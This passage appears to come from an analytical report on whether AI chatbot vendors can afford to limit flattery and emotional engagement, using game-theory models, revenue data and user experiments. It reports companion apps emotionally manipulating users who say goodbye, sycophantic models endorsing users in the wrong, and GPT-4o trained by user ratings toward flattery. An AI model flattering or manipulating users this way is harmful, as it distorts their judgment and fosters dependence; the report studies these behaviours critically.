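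Anthropic and Microsoft may have reasons to hold back other than expecting to profit from it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and its stated public purpose. Such a company might hold back even if it lost money by doing so. Microsoft earns most of its money from business software and cloud computing, so it can turn down erotica at little cost.

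### Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic is the best example for the view that restraint can pay. Its revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). A company can evidently grow very large without selling ads or romantic companions.

Most of this money comes from businesses. In the first half of 2026, usage-based charges brought in $13.06 billion, about 80% of revenue, and subscriptions brought in $3.22 billion, according to 华尔街见闻's Chinese article on the filing, *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (roughly, "I read the prospectus and finally know why Anthropic doesn't care about users"). Since the subscriptions include business plans, individual subscribers must account for less than a fifth of revenue. Individual developers can pay usage charges too, so that 80% may not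 all come from businesses, but MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* also puts the share from enterprise clients at more than 80%.

Anthropic's IPO filing offers some support for a link between candor and sales. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic believes businesses choose Claude partly because it is built to follow written rules on safety and honesty. That is plausible, but Anthropic would also want future shareholders to believe it.

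Other explanations fit the numbers better. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an analyst calls Claude Code, the company's programming agent, the biggest catalyst of its growth. Spending by business users supports this. 华尔街见闻 reports that people on Claude's Enterprise plan who don't use Claude Code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average. The top 5% of those who do use it cost about 20 times as much, and few of these employers are likely to be paying for a chatbot's restraint on companionship.

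Restraint is also a poor explanation for the timing. Anthropic has never sold an ad, so that unchanged policy can't account for the drop in its quarterly growth, which Nolan reports fell from about 144% to about 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals'. Price matters too. Nolan notes that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off third-quarter revenue growth, and Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes an executive who calls the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential".

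Cause and effect may even run the other way, with business revenue making restraint affordable. Anthropic's income doesn't fit the theory of fixed prices very well, since most of it rises with use. But an hour of affectionate chat on a free account only costs the company money. It counts computing power for free users as a sales and marketing expense, according to 华尔街见闻. A companion app that dropped the same features would lose part of what it sells.

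## The view that restraint must be shared

A companion app might still drop those features if its rivals dropped them too, because users who missed them could not find them elsewhere. On this view, some vendors would like to hold back but can do so only together. Rebecca Winthrop, who directs an education center at the Brookings Institution, made this point when she opened its webinar on regulation, *AI Companion Bots as a Public Health Issue* (2026). She said it is hard for one company to design better companions for young people on its own, because it then loses market share.

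Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) made the general argument for this view in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, while working with OpenAI. They describe a collective action problem, of which the prisoner's dilemma is one form. They worried that companies would cut safety work to release products sooner. Competition over warmth differs because it has no end point, so vendors can watch and respond to each other for years.

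Not every collective action problem is worth solving. Askell and colleagues point out that a price war is a collective action problem for the companies in it but benefits customers, whereas competition that leads to pollution harms the public. An agreement to stop chatbots from pleading with users not to leave looks more like an agreement to pollute less. But many people choose a chatbot for its warmth, so an agreement to make chatbots less warm is closer to price fixing, and a court applying antitrust law might see it that way.

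### When each vendor would hold back if it trusted the others

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a vendor earns more by pushing engagement even if it is certain that its rival will hold back. In an assurance game, it prefers to hold back as long as it expects the same of its rival. Suppose that a vendor that pushes alone gets all the bad press and lawsuits, at a cost of 4, while two vendors that both push attract too little blame individually for it to matter. The invented profits then become:

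| | B holds back | B pushes engagement |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 5, 9 |
| A pushes engagement | 9, 5 | 8, 8 |

If B holds back, A now earns 10 by holding back too and 9 by pushing. If B pushes, A still does better by pushing. It is therefore stable for both vendors to hold back or for both to push, and they could be stuck in the second, worse outcome only because neither trusts the other to change.

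For assurance to matter, the blame has to fall mainly on a vendor that pushes alone. If pushing cost A 4 whatever the rival did, A would earn more by holding back in either case (10 instead of 9, or 5 instead of 4), so it would hold back without assurance.

How much trust A needs depends on the probability, p, that B will hold back. Holding back is worth it if

10p + 5(1 − p) ≥ 9p + 8(1 − p),

which means that p must be at least 0.75. More rivals make this harder. If A has five rivals, any one of which could spoil the outcome by pushing, A must be about 94% sure of each of them, assuming that they decide independently.

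Askell and colleagues list five conditions that help companies cooperate: trust, a large gain from cooperating, a small loss for a company that cooperates alone, a small gain from exploiting others, and a large loss if everyone defects. The loss from cooperating alone matters a lot here. If a lone restrained vendor earned 7 instead of 5, A would need to be only 50% sure that B would also hold back. A developer that earns most of its money from businesses may be in roughly that position, so it is a natural candidate to hold back first.

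In an assurance game, if A visibly commits to restraint first, B's best response is to follow, so a single developer could change the whole market. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, B would instead take A's users.

It isn't clear whether chatbot vendors would hold back if they trusted their rivals to do the same. Askell and colleagues believe that many AI companies would prefer risk levels closer to what is best for society, and they warn that treating companies as purely profit-driven can be self-fulfilling. But Mark Zuckerberg reportedly complained that Meta's companion staff were too cautious, which doesn't suggest that he was waiting for such trust. A vendor's public support for common standards is weak evidence that it would follow them, because a vendor that planned to break an agreement would still want its rivals to sign.

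### Repetition and the threat of retaliation

Even in a prisoner's dilemma, vendors can sustain restraint if they compete repeatedly. Suppose both hold back until either one pushes, and then both push forever after. With the original profits, a vendor that breaks the arrangement earns 13 once and then 8 in every later round, instead of 10 in every round.

Whether that is tempting depends on the vendor's discount factor, δ, which is how much a dollar of profit in the next round is worth to it now. If δ is 0.6, that dollar is worth 60 cents. The discount factor is lower for vendors that are impatient or might fail before the next round. A start-up with a 30% chance of failing before then can't have a discount factor above 0.7.

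Earning 10 in every round is worth 10 + 10δ + 10δ² and so on, which adds up to 10 / (1 − δ). Restraint therefore holds if

10 / (1 − δ) ≥ 13 + 8δ / (1 − δ),

or δ ≥ (13 − 10) / (13 − 8) = 0.6.

In the two-chatbot example, the profits from Ichihashi and Kim's model with costly addictiveness give a slightly easier condition of (2.125 − 2) / (2.125 − 1.875) = 0.5. An established company that compares one year with the next should easily meet either condition. But repetition makes restraint possible without guaranteeing it, because pushing is still each vendor's best response if it expects the other to push in every round.

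In this market, a vendor retaliates against a rival by making its own chatbot more flattering or harder to leave, so much of the harm falls on its own users. A developer that holds back on principle might refuse to do this, and rivals could then exploit its restraint without fear of retaliation. Unconditional restraint may be admirable, but in a prisoner's dilemma it gives rivals no reason to hold back too.

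### Detecting a vendor that cheats

The calculation assumes the other vendor notices cheating after one round. If it takes k rounds to notice, the cheater earns 13 in each of them, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 0.6. A vendor that values next year's profit at 80% of this year's is deterred if its rivals would catch it within about 2.3 years. A struggling start-up that values next year's profit at 50% of this year's is deterred only if its rivals would catch it within about nine months.

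Sycophancy is especially hard to catch, partly because there is no agreed way to measure it. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* uses three measures. The main one counts the considerations in a reply for and against what the user was already inclined to do. The other two assess whether the model flatters or criticizes the user and whether it appears to agree. Under the main measure, 24.4% of combinations of model, task and user's leaning had no considerations on either side, and the researchers scored these as evenly balanced. The rater was Claude Sonnet 4, made by Anthropic, one of the eight companies whose models it rated. That choice of rater is reasonable in a research paper, but a company accused of cheating would surely object to it.

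The study also sampled only each model's first response. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained companionship to lower well-being through less contact with people, and warns that a pattern of use can create risks even when no single exchange is harmful. To detect those risks, rivals or auditors would need records of long relationships, which vendors hold and have good privacy reasons not to share.

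A vendor can also break an agreement without meaning to, because training on users' ratings could make its chatbot drift toward flattery, much as El and Zou's models drifted toward deception. If every sign of drift triggered permanent retaliation, a 5% chance of a false alarm each quarter would end even an agreement that everyone honored after five years on average. A workable agreement would need milder penalties and a chance to correct mistakes, but these would also deter cheating somewhat less.

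### Outsiders and vendors with more to gain

Some vendors gain more from engagement than others, so they give up more under the same agreement. The table uses invented profits to show how this changes the discount factor each vendor needs to keep the agreement.

| Vendor | Profit if both hold back | If only this vendor pushes | If both push | Lowest discount factor that sustains restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
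| Assistant sold mainly to businesses | 10 | 11 | 8 | 0.33 |
| Vendor in the original example | 10 | 13 | 8 | 0.60 |
| Companion app | 10 | 18 | 9 | 0.89 |
| Companion app that prefers the race | 10 | 18 | 11 | None |

The last vendor earns more when every vendor competes on warmth and companionship than when all of them hold back, so the threat of a race doesn't deter it. Such vendors may well exist. Public Citizen describes Lovey Dovey, the most lucrative companion product of 2025, as promising users "exciting romantic chats". Its maker would have little left to sell under a strict agreement.

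New vendors can also enter after the others have agreed, and the incumbents' restraint gives them an opening. In the original example, members of an agreement earn 10 each by holding back and 8 each if everyone competes on warmth. Once outsiders have taken more than a fifth of the members' profits, the members would do better to abandon the agreement and compete, if that would bring their profits back to 8.

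Open-weight models make it cheaper to enter the market, because anyone can download them and train them further. If a developer released a candid model this way, someone else could turn it into a flattering companion. An agreement among the largest companies could still cover most people who use general assistants, but it would do less for those who seek out a companion. How much the companies in the agreement would lose depends on whether their own users would consider switching to companion apps.

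### Calls for common standards

The closest thing to a meeting of the relevant vendors was a workshop at Stanford on November 17, 2025. Stanford researchers organized it with Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon University and Evan Frondorf and Ryn Linthicum of Anthropic. Participants came from OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Character.AI, among others. xAI and Replika aren't on Stanford's list of organizations.

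The resulting report came out in September 2026. In it, Linthicum and the other organizers say that companies should build safeguards, academics should follow users over time and develop shared benchmarks, and policymakers should set standards for age checks and liability. They also want vendors to work more closely with universities, since vendors have the data on real use and academics have more independence. A central theme is that companions should give people practice for human relationships without replacing them.

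Shared benchmarks and access to data would help with monitoring. But these are recommendations, and Stanford's summary mentions no company that promised to follow them. The participants disagreed about adult role-play and emotional intimacy, so a common rule on either would be hard to write. The report favors checking age once on the device instead of in every app, but no trusted third-party system can do this at scale.

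The nonprofit All Tech Is Human is more specific about what a companion shouldn't do. In All Tech Is Human's *Community Reflections and Multistakeholder Recommendations* (2026), David Ryan Polgar, Leah Ferentinos and their contributors make four recommendations:

- Design companions to support human relationships, without claims such as "I'm the only one who understands you" or any suggestion that the companion is irreplaceable.
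- Treat emotional manipulation as a safety risk, with legal standards against using it to increase engagement or revenue.
- Treat intimate conversations as high-risk data, keep them only briefly, and ask for explicit consent before using them for anything else.
- Make clear who is responsible for harm, and provide independent audits and a way for users to seek redress.

The recommendations also call for researchers to develop measures of dependency and "coercive affirmation", and for investors to require assessments of a product's emotional impact before funding it. Investors could put pressure on start-ups that would never join an agreement among large companies. The recommendations draw on feedback from more than 25 experts and on what the group calls a non-scientific survey of 108 people from its own community. They therefore show what people in the field want, but provide little evidence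 of what vendors would accept.

Other proposals focus on young people. After testing Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and others, Common Sense Media recommended safety standards and said that nobody under 18 should use social companions (*AI Companions Decoded*, 2025). *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) proposes guardrails based partly on consultations meant to connect developmental science with industry practice, and treats a chatbot's human-like features as something designers can turn down to reduce risk. G7 leaders called for AI systems suited to the user's age, including chatbots that adapt their language for children, and for a harmonized framework to replace isolated national rules, according to the Brookings Institution's *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Minors are probably the easiest place to start, since few vendors would publicly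 defend making chatbots more enticing to children.

### The Paris Call

In November 2026 several large AI companies signed a joint commitment, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The full text, in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), doesn't mention companionship, sycophancy or emotional reliance. It focuses on dangerous misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and on models that escape human control. Developers promise to disclose "known risks", which could include emotional dependence if read broadly, but the text doesn't require them to measure it.

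Some of its provisions would suit an agreement on companionship. The signatories want common evaluation methods, results published in a standard format, and a public repository of tests. Developers also agree to support independent evaluation where it is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them plenty of room to decline. They acknowledge the danger of people removing safeguards from open-weight models but don't say how they would prevent it.

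Membership is a bigger problem. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google and Meta did not. The lists of signatories don't include xAI, Character.AI or Replika either. An agreement on companionship with the same members would leave out most of the vendors with the most to gain from breaking it. Stanciuc also quotes the French safety group CeSIA as saying the declaration lacks teeth.

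### Evidence that shared restraint works

Vendors would first need to agree on a measure and fix it before anyone knows the scores. This is feasible for visible features. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) provides a template for evaluating companion apps, with questions about manipulative design, human-like features and erotica. Work on subtler harms is at an earlier stage. The Stanford Center for Digital Health brought researchers, companies and policymakers together to discuss how to define the harms of chatbots and how to measure them in real use.

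Someone other than the vendors would then have to do the checking, using ordinary accounts that the vendors can't recognize, including some with months of history. If the agreement works, scores should improve among members and stay the same among comparable outsiders. If both groups improved equally, a new law or a change in public taste would be a more likely explanation than the agreement.

The most convincing evidence would be a vendor that kept its promise even when that hurt its business. For example, a member of an agreement might lose users to a more flattering outsider for a year and still refuse to match it, while the other members also held back. Promises to give up something a vendor barely sells, such as Microsoft's refusal to offer erotica, aren't evidence of this. If the vendor kept holding back after the others had abandoned the agreement, and its profits didn't suffer, restraint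 probably never had to be shared.

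## Whether users choose warmer and more agreeable models

How many users a developer would lose by making its chatbot less flattering than a rival's depends on how much people like flattery. If they don't care for it, the developer can hold back without losing many users. Several research teams have tested this by giving people chatbots that differ in how agreeable, friendly or clingy they are.

### Advice on personal conflicts

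The best evidence that people prefer sycophancy comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026). They first compared 11 models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. The models also sided with the poster in 51% of a set of Reddit posts about personal conflicts where Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

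Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict of this kind and read a reply that endorsed or disapproved of their actions. In the third, 800 participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a sycophantic or a disapproving chatbot for eight turns.

Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more, and rated their willingness to return to it 0.6 to 1 point higher on a seven-point scale. After the live chats, those who had used the sycophantic chatbot were 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

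One of the experiments also varied whether the replies had a friendly, human-like tone or a neutral, machine-like one. Tone had no significant effect on rated quality or on willingness to return. A vendor therefore can't count on a friendly tone to win back people who dislike its candor. However, these participants read only a single reply, and friendliness may matter more in a long conversation.

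The candid chatbot in these experiments told people that they were wrong, which is harsher than most restraint would be. Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included one. In that study, 500 people briefly discussed a personal situation with three unlabeled chatbots: a sycophantic one, a neutral one that offered several perspectives without taking sides, and a challenging one that questioned the user's views. Of these people, 54.6% said they would most want to keep talking to the sycophantic chatbot. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

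The other 45.4% chose the neutral or the challenging chatbot. Anyone who picked the sycophantic chatbot out of three would presumably also pick it out of two, so a restrained vendor with one sycophantic rival could win at most about 45% of these people. A similar share of the whole market would still be a very large business.

Ibrahim and colleagues also studied repeated use, in a trial with 1,364 Americans. Some had no chatbot, and the rest were assigned a chatbot with one of the three styles for 12 conversations over three weeks. They discussed situations in which they might be acting unwisely, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. People with the sycophantic chatbot consistently found their conversations more helpful than the others did. They also felt increasingly understood, even though the chatbot remembered nothing from one conversation to the next. By the end they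 were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family, and they were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

About 16% of the people with a chatbot didn't finish all 12 conversations. This share didn't differ significantly between the three styles, so the candid chatbots didn't seem to make more people quit. However, participants received a bonus for finishing, so this is weak evidence about paying customers.

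### More flattery than usual

The economists John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann found a slight preference in the other direction. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, 1,510 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest some money, how much to give to a stranger, or what someone owes in tax. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or talked for a few minutes with one of two chatbots. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, but one also had instructions to help people feel confident in their leaning. In an average conversation, 62% of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic one.

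Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. When asked whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later decision, about 65% said yes. The researchers carried out this choice for 1% of participants, so it had a small chance of mattering. Extra sycophancy lowered the share who said yes by 1.5 percentage points, though that drop could be due to chance (p < 0.10). Using GPT-5.2 instead of the older GPT-4o raised the share by more than 5 points, so for decisions like these, a vendor has more to gain from a better model than from adjusting its flattery.

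Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already be close to users' "bliss point", the level of validation that people like best. If so, a small cut in flattery would make a vendor's chatbot only slightly less appealing, because preferences are usually fairly flat near a peak.

However, we can't tell from the experiment where the peak is. If the share of people who want the same chatbot again falls with the square of the distance from the peak, the measured drop of 1.5 points is consistent with any peak below about 70% supporting considerations. The table shows what three possible peaks would mean for a vendor that balanced its chatbot, with 50% of considerations on each side.

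| Bliss point (share of supporting considerations) | Effect of going from 62% to 50% on the share who want the same chatbot again |
|---|---|
| 55% | +0.1 percentage points |
| 62% | −0.9 percentage points |
| 67% | −4.9 percentage points |

So restraint could leave a chatbot's appeal to users unchanged, or reduce it by about three times as much as the extra flattery did. Conlon and Schwardmann would have needed a third chatbot, less sycophantic than usual, to find out which.

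The researchers also tested whether the market is moving toward more flattery by sending the experiment's opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. The first few models released were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but since 2024 there has been only a slight upward trend, which could be noise (p = 0.136). Even if the trend is real, models would take about ten years to match the more sycophantic chatbot in the experiment. This is evidence against a fast race to flatter, at least up to May 2026, when the paper came out, but it doesn't show why flattery hasn't risen faster. Companies may have reached the level that users like best, or they may have held back because of criticism.

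### Warmth over four weeks

Models have become warmer, though. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on how much they sought a relationship with the user. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year on a scale from 1 to 10. If vendors are in a race, the evidence for it is clearer in warmth than in agreement.

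Kirk and colleagues used their steering vector to make five versions of a Llama model, from cold and formal to intensely friendly. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults one version to talk with briefly every weekday for four weeks. On 100-point scales, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the relationship-avoiding ones, but no more helpful. They preferred moderate friendliness to the most intense kind.

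The relationship-seeking versions were 11 points more engaging in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. People had grown tired of the friendly versions and liked the cold ones more than they had at first. A vendor that judges warmth by first impressions will therefore overestimate what it would lose by making its model more reserved.

Attachment didn't fade in the same way. People with relationship-seeking versions felt sadder when conversations ended than other users did, and this difference grew over the month. They may have enjoyed the chatbot less while becoming more reluctant to give it up, which would help a vendor keep them as users.

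### Companions that object to a goodbye

Companion apps sometimes play on this reluctance. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), the working paper mentioned earlier, tested how six popular apps reply to goodbyes. GPT-4o played the user in 200 short conversations on each app, and every conversation ended with a goodbye. Five of the apps used emotional manipulation, in an average of 37.4% of their replies to the goodbyes. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellness and belongs to a public benefit corporation, never used it.

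De Freitas and colleagues then tested such replies on people. In one experiment, 1,161 participants talked to a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another, 1,137 participants read a single goodbye exchange from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table combines the results of both experiments.

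| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Average time spent afterward | Messages sent afterward | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in role-play) | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
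| Says it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

The increases look large because almost nobody stays after a neutral goodbye. Even the most effective reply kept people less than a minute and a half longer. The hint kept people talking by making them curious, while the other replies made some of them angry enough to write back. Enjoyment didn't explain why they stayed. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in about 75% of them people repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite about it, as if they didn't want to offend the chatbot.

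A vendor probably loses little by giving up the clingiest replies. Saying "I exist solely for you" gained 26 seconds of use but raised the intention to quit by 24 points. But the people who reported these intentions had no history with the app, and an attached user might be more forgiving.

The hint is different because it held people longest and caused no measurable backlash. Users are unlikely to punish a rival for using it, so a vendor that refuses to use it gives up some conversation time, though not much. De Freitas and colleagues examined two sets of companion conversations and found a goodbye in only about 12% of them. If the hint adds 82 seconds to each of those, it adds about ten seconds to the average conversation.

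### Whether warmth makes models less accurate

A developer that wants a friendly but candid model also needs to know whether it can build one. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models on real conversations with the replies rewritten to sound warmer. They then asked the models factual and medical questions and tested whether the models would promote conspiracy theories. Before warmth training, error rates ranged from 4% to 35% depending on the task. The training raised them by 7.4 percentage points on average, by 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and by about 12 points when the user expressed sadness.

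Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher also trained three of the models on the same conversations but with cold, concise replies, to check whether retraining itself had reduced accuracy. Those models did about as well as the originals, and sometimes better. Simply instructing a model to be warm also reduced accuracy, but less consistently.

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute that warmth causes the drop in accuracy seen in models trained to be warm. They trained three models on about 16,000 public ChatGPT conversations, once with the original replies and once with the replies rewritten to be warm. Training on the original replies lowered scores about as much as training on the warm ones, and sometimes more. For example, a Llama model scored 9 percentage points lower on a test of truthfulness after training on either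 version. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the decline to a mismatch between casual conversations and the tasks in the tests.

The two teams trained their controls on different data, which may explain why the results appear to contradict each other. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations and left their control's replies unedited, while the other study used replies rewritten to be cold. The unedited replies were old ChatGPT replies and may have been poor examples to learn from.

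Shi and colleagues next trained the models on a smaller set of examples that matched the tests. In one version, every reply was warm. In the other, the tone suited the task: direct for mathematics, firm where a user might want flattery, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. On a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, uniform warmth lowered scores by 9 to 23 percentage points. The adaptive tone did better in all three models, with changes ranging from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 20. Their own data therefore suggest that warmth in every reply harms honesty, but that warmth used only where it suits the task does not necessarily do so.

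Even the adaptive tone raised the Llama model's share of non-sycophantic answers only from 3.7% to 9.6% on questions that invited agreement with the user. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers exploratory evidence that warmth and sycophancy can be separated. In four models, empathetic training weakened the link between the internal patterns for warmth and those for complying with harmful requests.

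A developer can therefore probably keep much of a model's warmth without making it less accurate, but only with careful training. Customers may not reward that effort, because people find it hard to tell when they are being flattered. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

### Why the results differ

The experiments on preference conflict less than they seem to, because they compared different levels of sycophancy. The sycophantic chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' live chats endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do, and people preferred it to one that disapproved of them. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot was also about as sycophantic as commercial models, and people slightly preferred it to one that flattered more. Both results make sense if users prefer roughly the current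 amount of flattery. That preference would discourage vendors from adding more, but it would also put a developer that offered much less at a disadvantage.

The topics differed too. Hearing that you treated your sister badly hurts more than hearing that you miscalculated a tax bill. Participants also earned a bonus for good answers on many of the economic decisions, so unhelpful flattery could cost them money. Conlon and Schwardmann expect that sycophancy may have stronger effects on decisions that touch people's identity or ego. The economic experiment is more relevant to a vendor whose customers mostly want help with work, and the experiments on personal conflicts are more relevant to one whose users confide in it.

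People may get used to a chatbot's friendliness sooner than they tire of hearing that they are right. The appeal of relationship-seeking behavior faded over four weeks in Kirk and colleagues' trial, while the sycophantic chatbot in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial kept its advantage for three weeks. The chatbots in the second trial had the same instructions on tone and differed only in how they treated the user's views. If flattery does keep its appeal longer, a developer would lose more by giving it up than by giving up warmth. The comparison is only suggestive, however, because the trials used different models and participants of different nationalities.

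None of the experiments measured whether users leave, which is what a vendor most wants to know. Participants who said they would return to a chatbot didn't have to do so, and even Conlon and Schwardmann's participants risked only a slightly worse conversation. The researchers produced the different styles with prompts or steering, whereas a vendor would train its model and might give it months of memories about the user. Participants also didn't have to weigh a chatbot's manner against its price, its abilities or their own habits. A difference of half a point on a rating scale might therefore mean many lost customers or almost none.

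### An experiment that could settle it

A vendor could answer this question by randomly assigning consenting users to different versions of its model. The experiment should last at least six months, because Kirk and colleagues found that first impressions can mislead. One version should be as warm as the standard model but flatter less, and another should be as candid as the standard model but more reserved. A companion app could add a version that never tries to keep users talking when they say goodbye.

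The main outcomes should be whether people still use the product at the end of the study, whether subscribers renew, and how much people use rival products, which the vendor would have to find out by asking them. Time spent would be a poor measure because it includes time spent arguing with a clingy chatbot. The vendor should report results separately for people who mainly want help with tasks and people who mainly want company, because an average could hide a large loss in one group.

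Large vendors have more than enough users for this. For a standard test with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of people needed in each version is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × r(1 − r) / d²,

where r is the share of users who normally stay and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. If 60% stay, detecting a change of one percentage point takes about 38,000 people per version. Detecting a tenth of a point takes about 3.8 million, which is still well under 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

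Such an experiment wouldn't show how rivals or new customers would respond to a restrained vendor. Rivals might flatter more, as in Ichihashi and Kim's model, but they wouldn't react to a hidden test on a small share of the vendor's users. A public promise of candor might attract new customers, but an experiment on existing users would leave them out. To measure that effect, the vendor could announce the change in some countries before others and compare how many people joined and left, although with so few countries the result would be less certain.

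For outsiders to trust a vendor's test of whether users choose warmer and more agreeable models, the vendor would have to publish its plan before starting, report every version it tried, and show how much the versions differed in warmth and sycophancy. It may not want to, since rivals would also learn from the results how much flattery is worth. Public reactions to ChatGPT's updates are a poor substitute, because people who complain about a change are not a random sample of users.

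## What happened when OpenAI changed ChatGPT's warmth

OpenAI has run experiments of this kind on its own users, though it hasn't published the numbers. It has also changed ChatGPT's manner twice in ways many people noticed. In April 2025 an update made the chatbot more flattering, and in August 2025 a new model made it less warm. Both times OpenAI responded to complaints within days.

### The April 2025 update

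On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, explains what went wrong. The company trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score a model's replies and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes reward agreement, and OpenAI believes the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

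An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering reply 0.6, while users' thumbs give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs have a weight of w and the main signal has a weight of 1 − w, the flattering reply wins when

0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w,

or when w is more than one third. A modest change in the weights can therefore switch what the model learns from candor to flattery.

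OpenAI tried several versions of the update on small groups of users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), cites four employees who said users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH validated users too quickly and did too much to keep them talking. But OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process, and it released HH because the user data looked good.

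Many users hated the update. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday and began withdrawing the update on Monday, April 28. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

The complaints are consistent with the test, because a model can infuriate its most vocal users while the average user comes back more often. The experiments in the previous section couldn't measure return visits, so the test is some of the best evidence that flattery raises use. But HH differed from the older model in other ways, such as how it used memory, and those differences may have contributed to the increase. OpenAI also hasn't said how large the increase was.

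In *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Wall Street Journal reporters Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) found signs of the same effect over a longer period. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o heavily on users' choices between pairs of replies, and ChatGPT collected millions of these choices a day. Someone who worked on the model told the reporters that the effect on the number of daily users was "like a 'wow' bump". Early versions trained this way had improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning, so the increase more likely came from their manner than their intelligence, though GPT-4o's ability to handle speech and images may also have contributed.

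If its own test was right, OpenAI lost some engagement by withdrawing HH. But it went back to a March version that Altman also considered too sycophantic, because it wanted to keep that version's gains in math, science and coding. The rollback therefore shows that a market leader can give up extreme flattery, but it doesn't show that a leader can make its model candid and stay competitive.

### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

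GPT-5, launched on August 7, 2025, was a more serious attempt at restraint. OpenAI described it as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o, and it pushed back more against delusional thinking. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist whose Stanford team worked with Common Sense Media to compare the two models, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems.

Some users found GPT-5 cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. The next day, in a post reproduced by Willison (2025), Altman announced that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o and that OpenAI would watch how much they used it. The Decoder (2025) reported that OpenAI also planned to make GPT-5 "warmer" once the launch had settled down.

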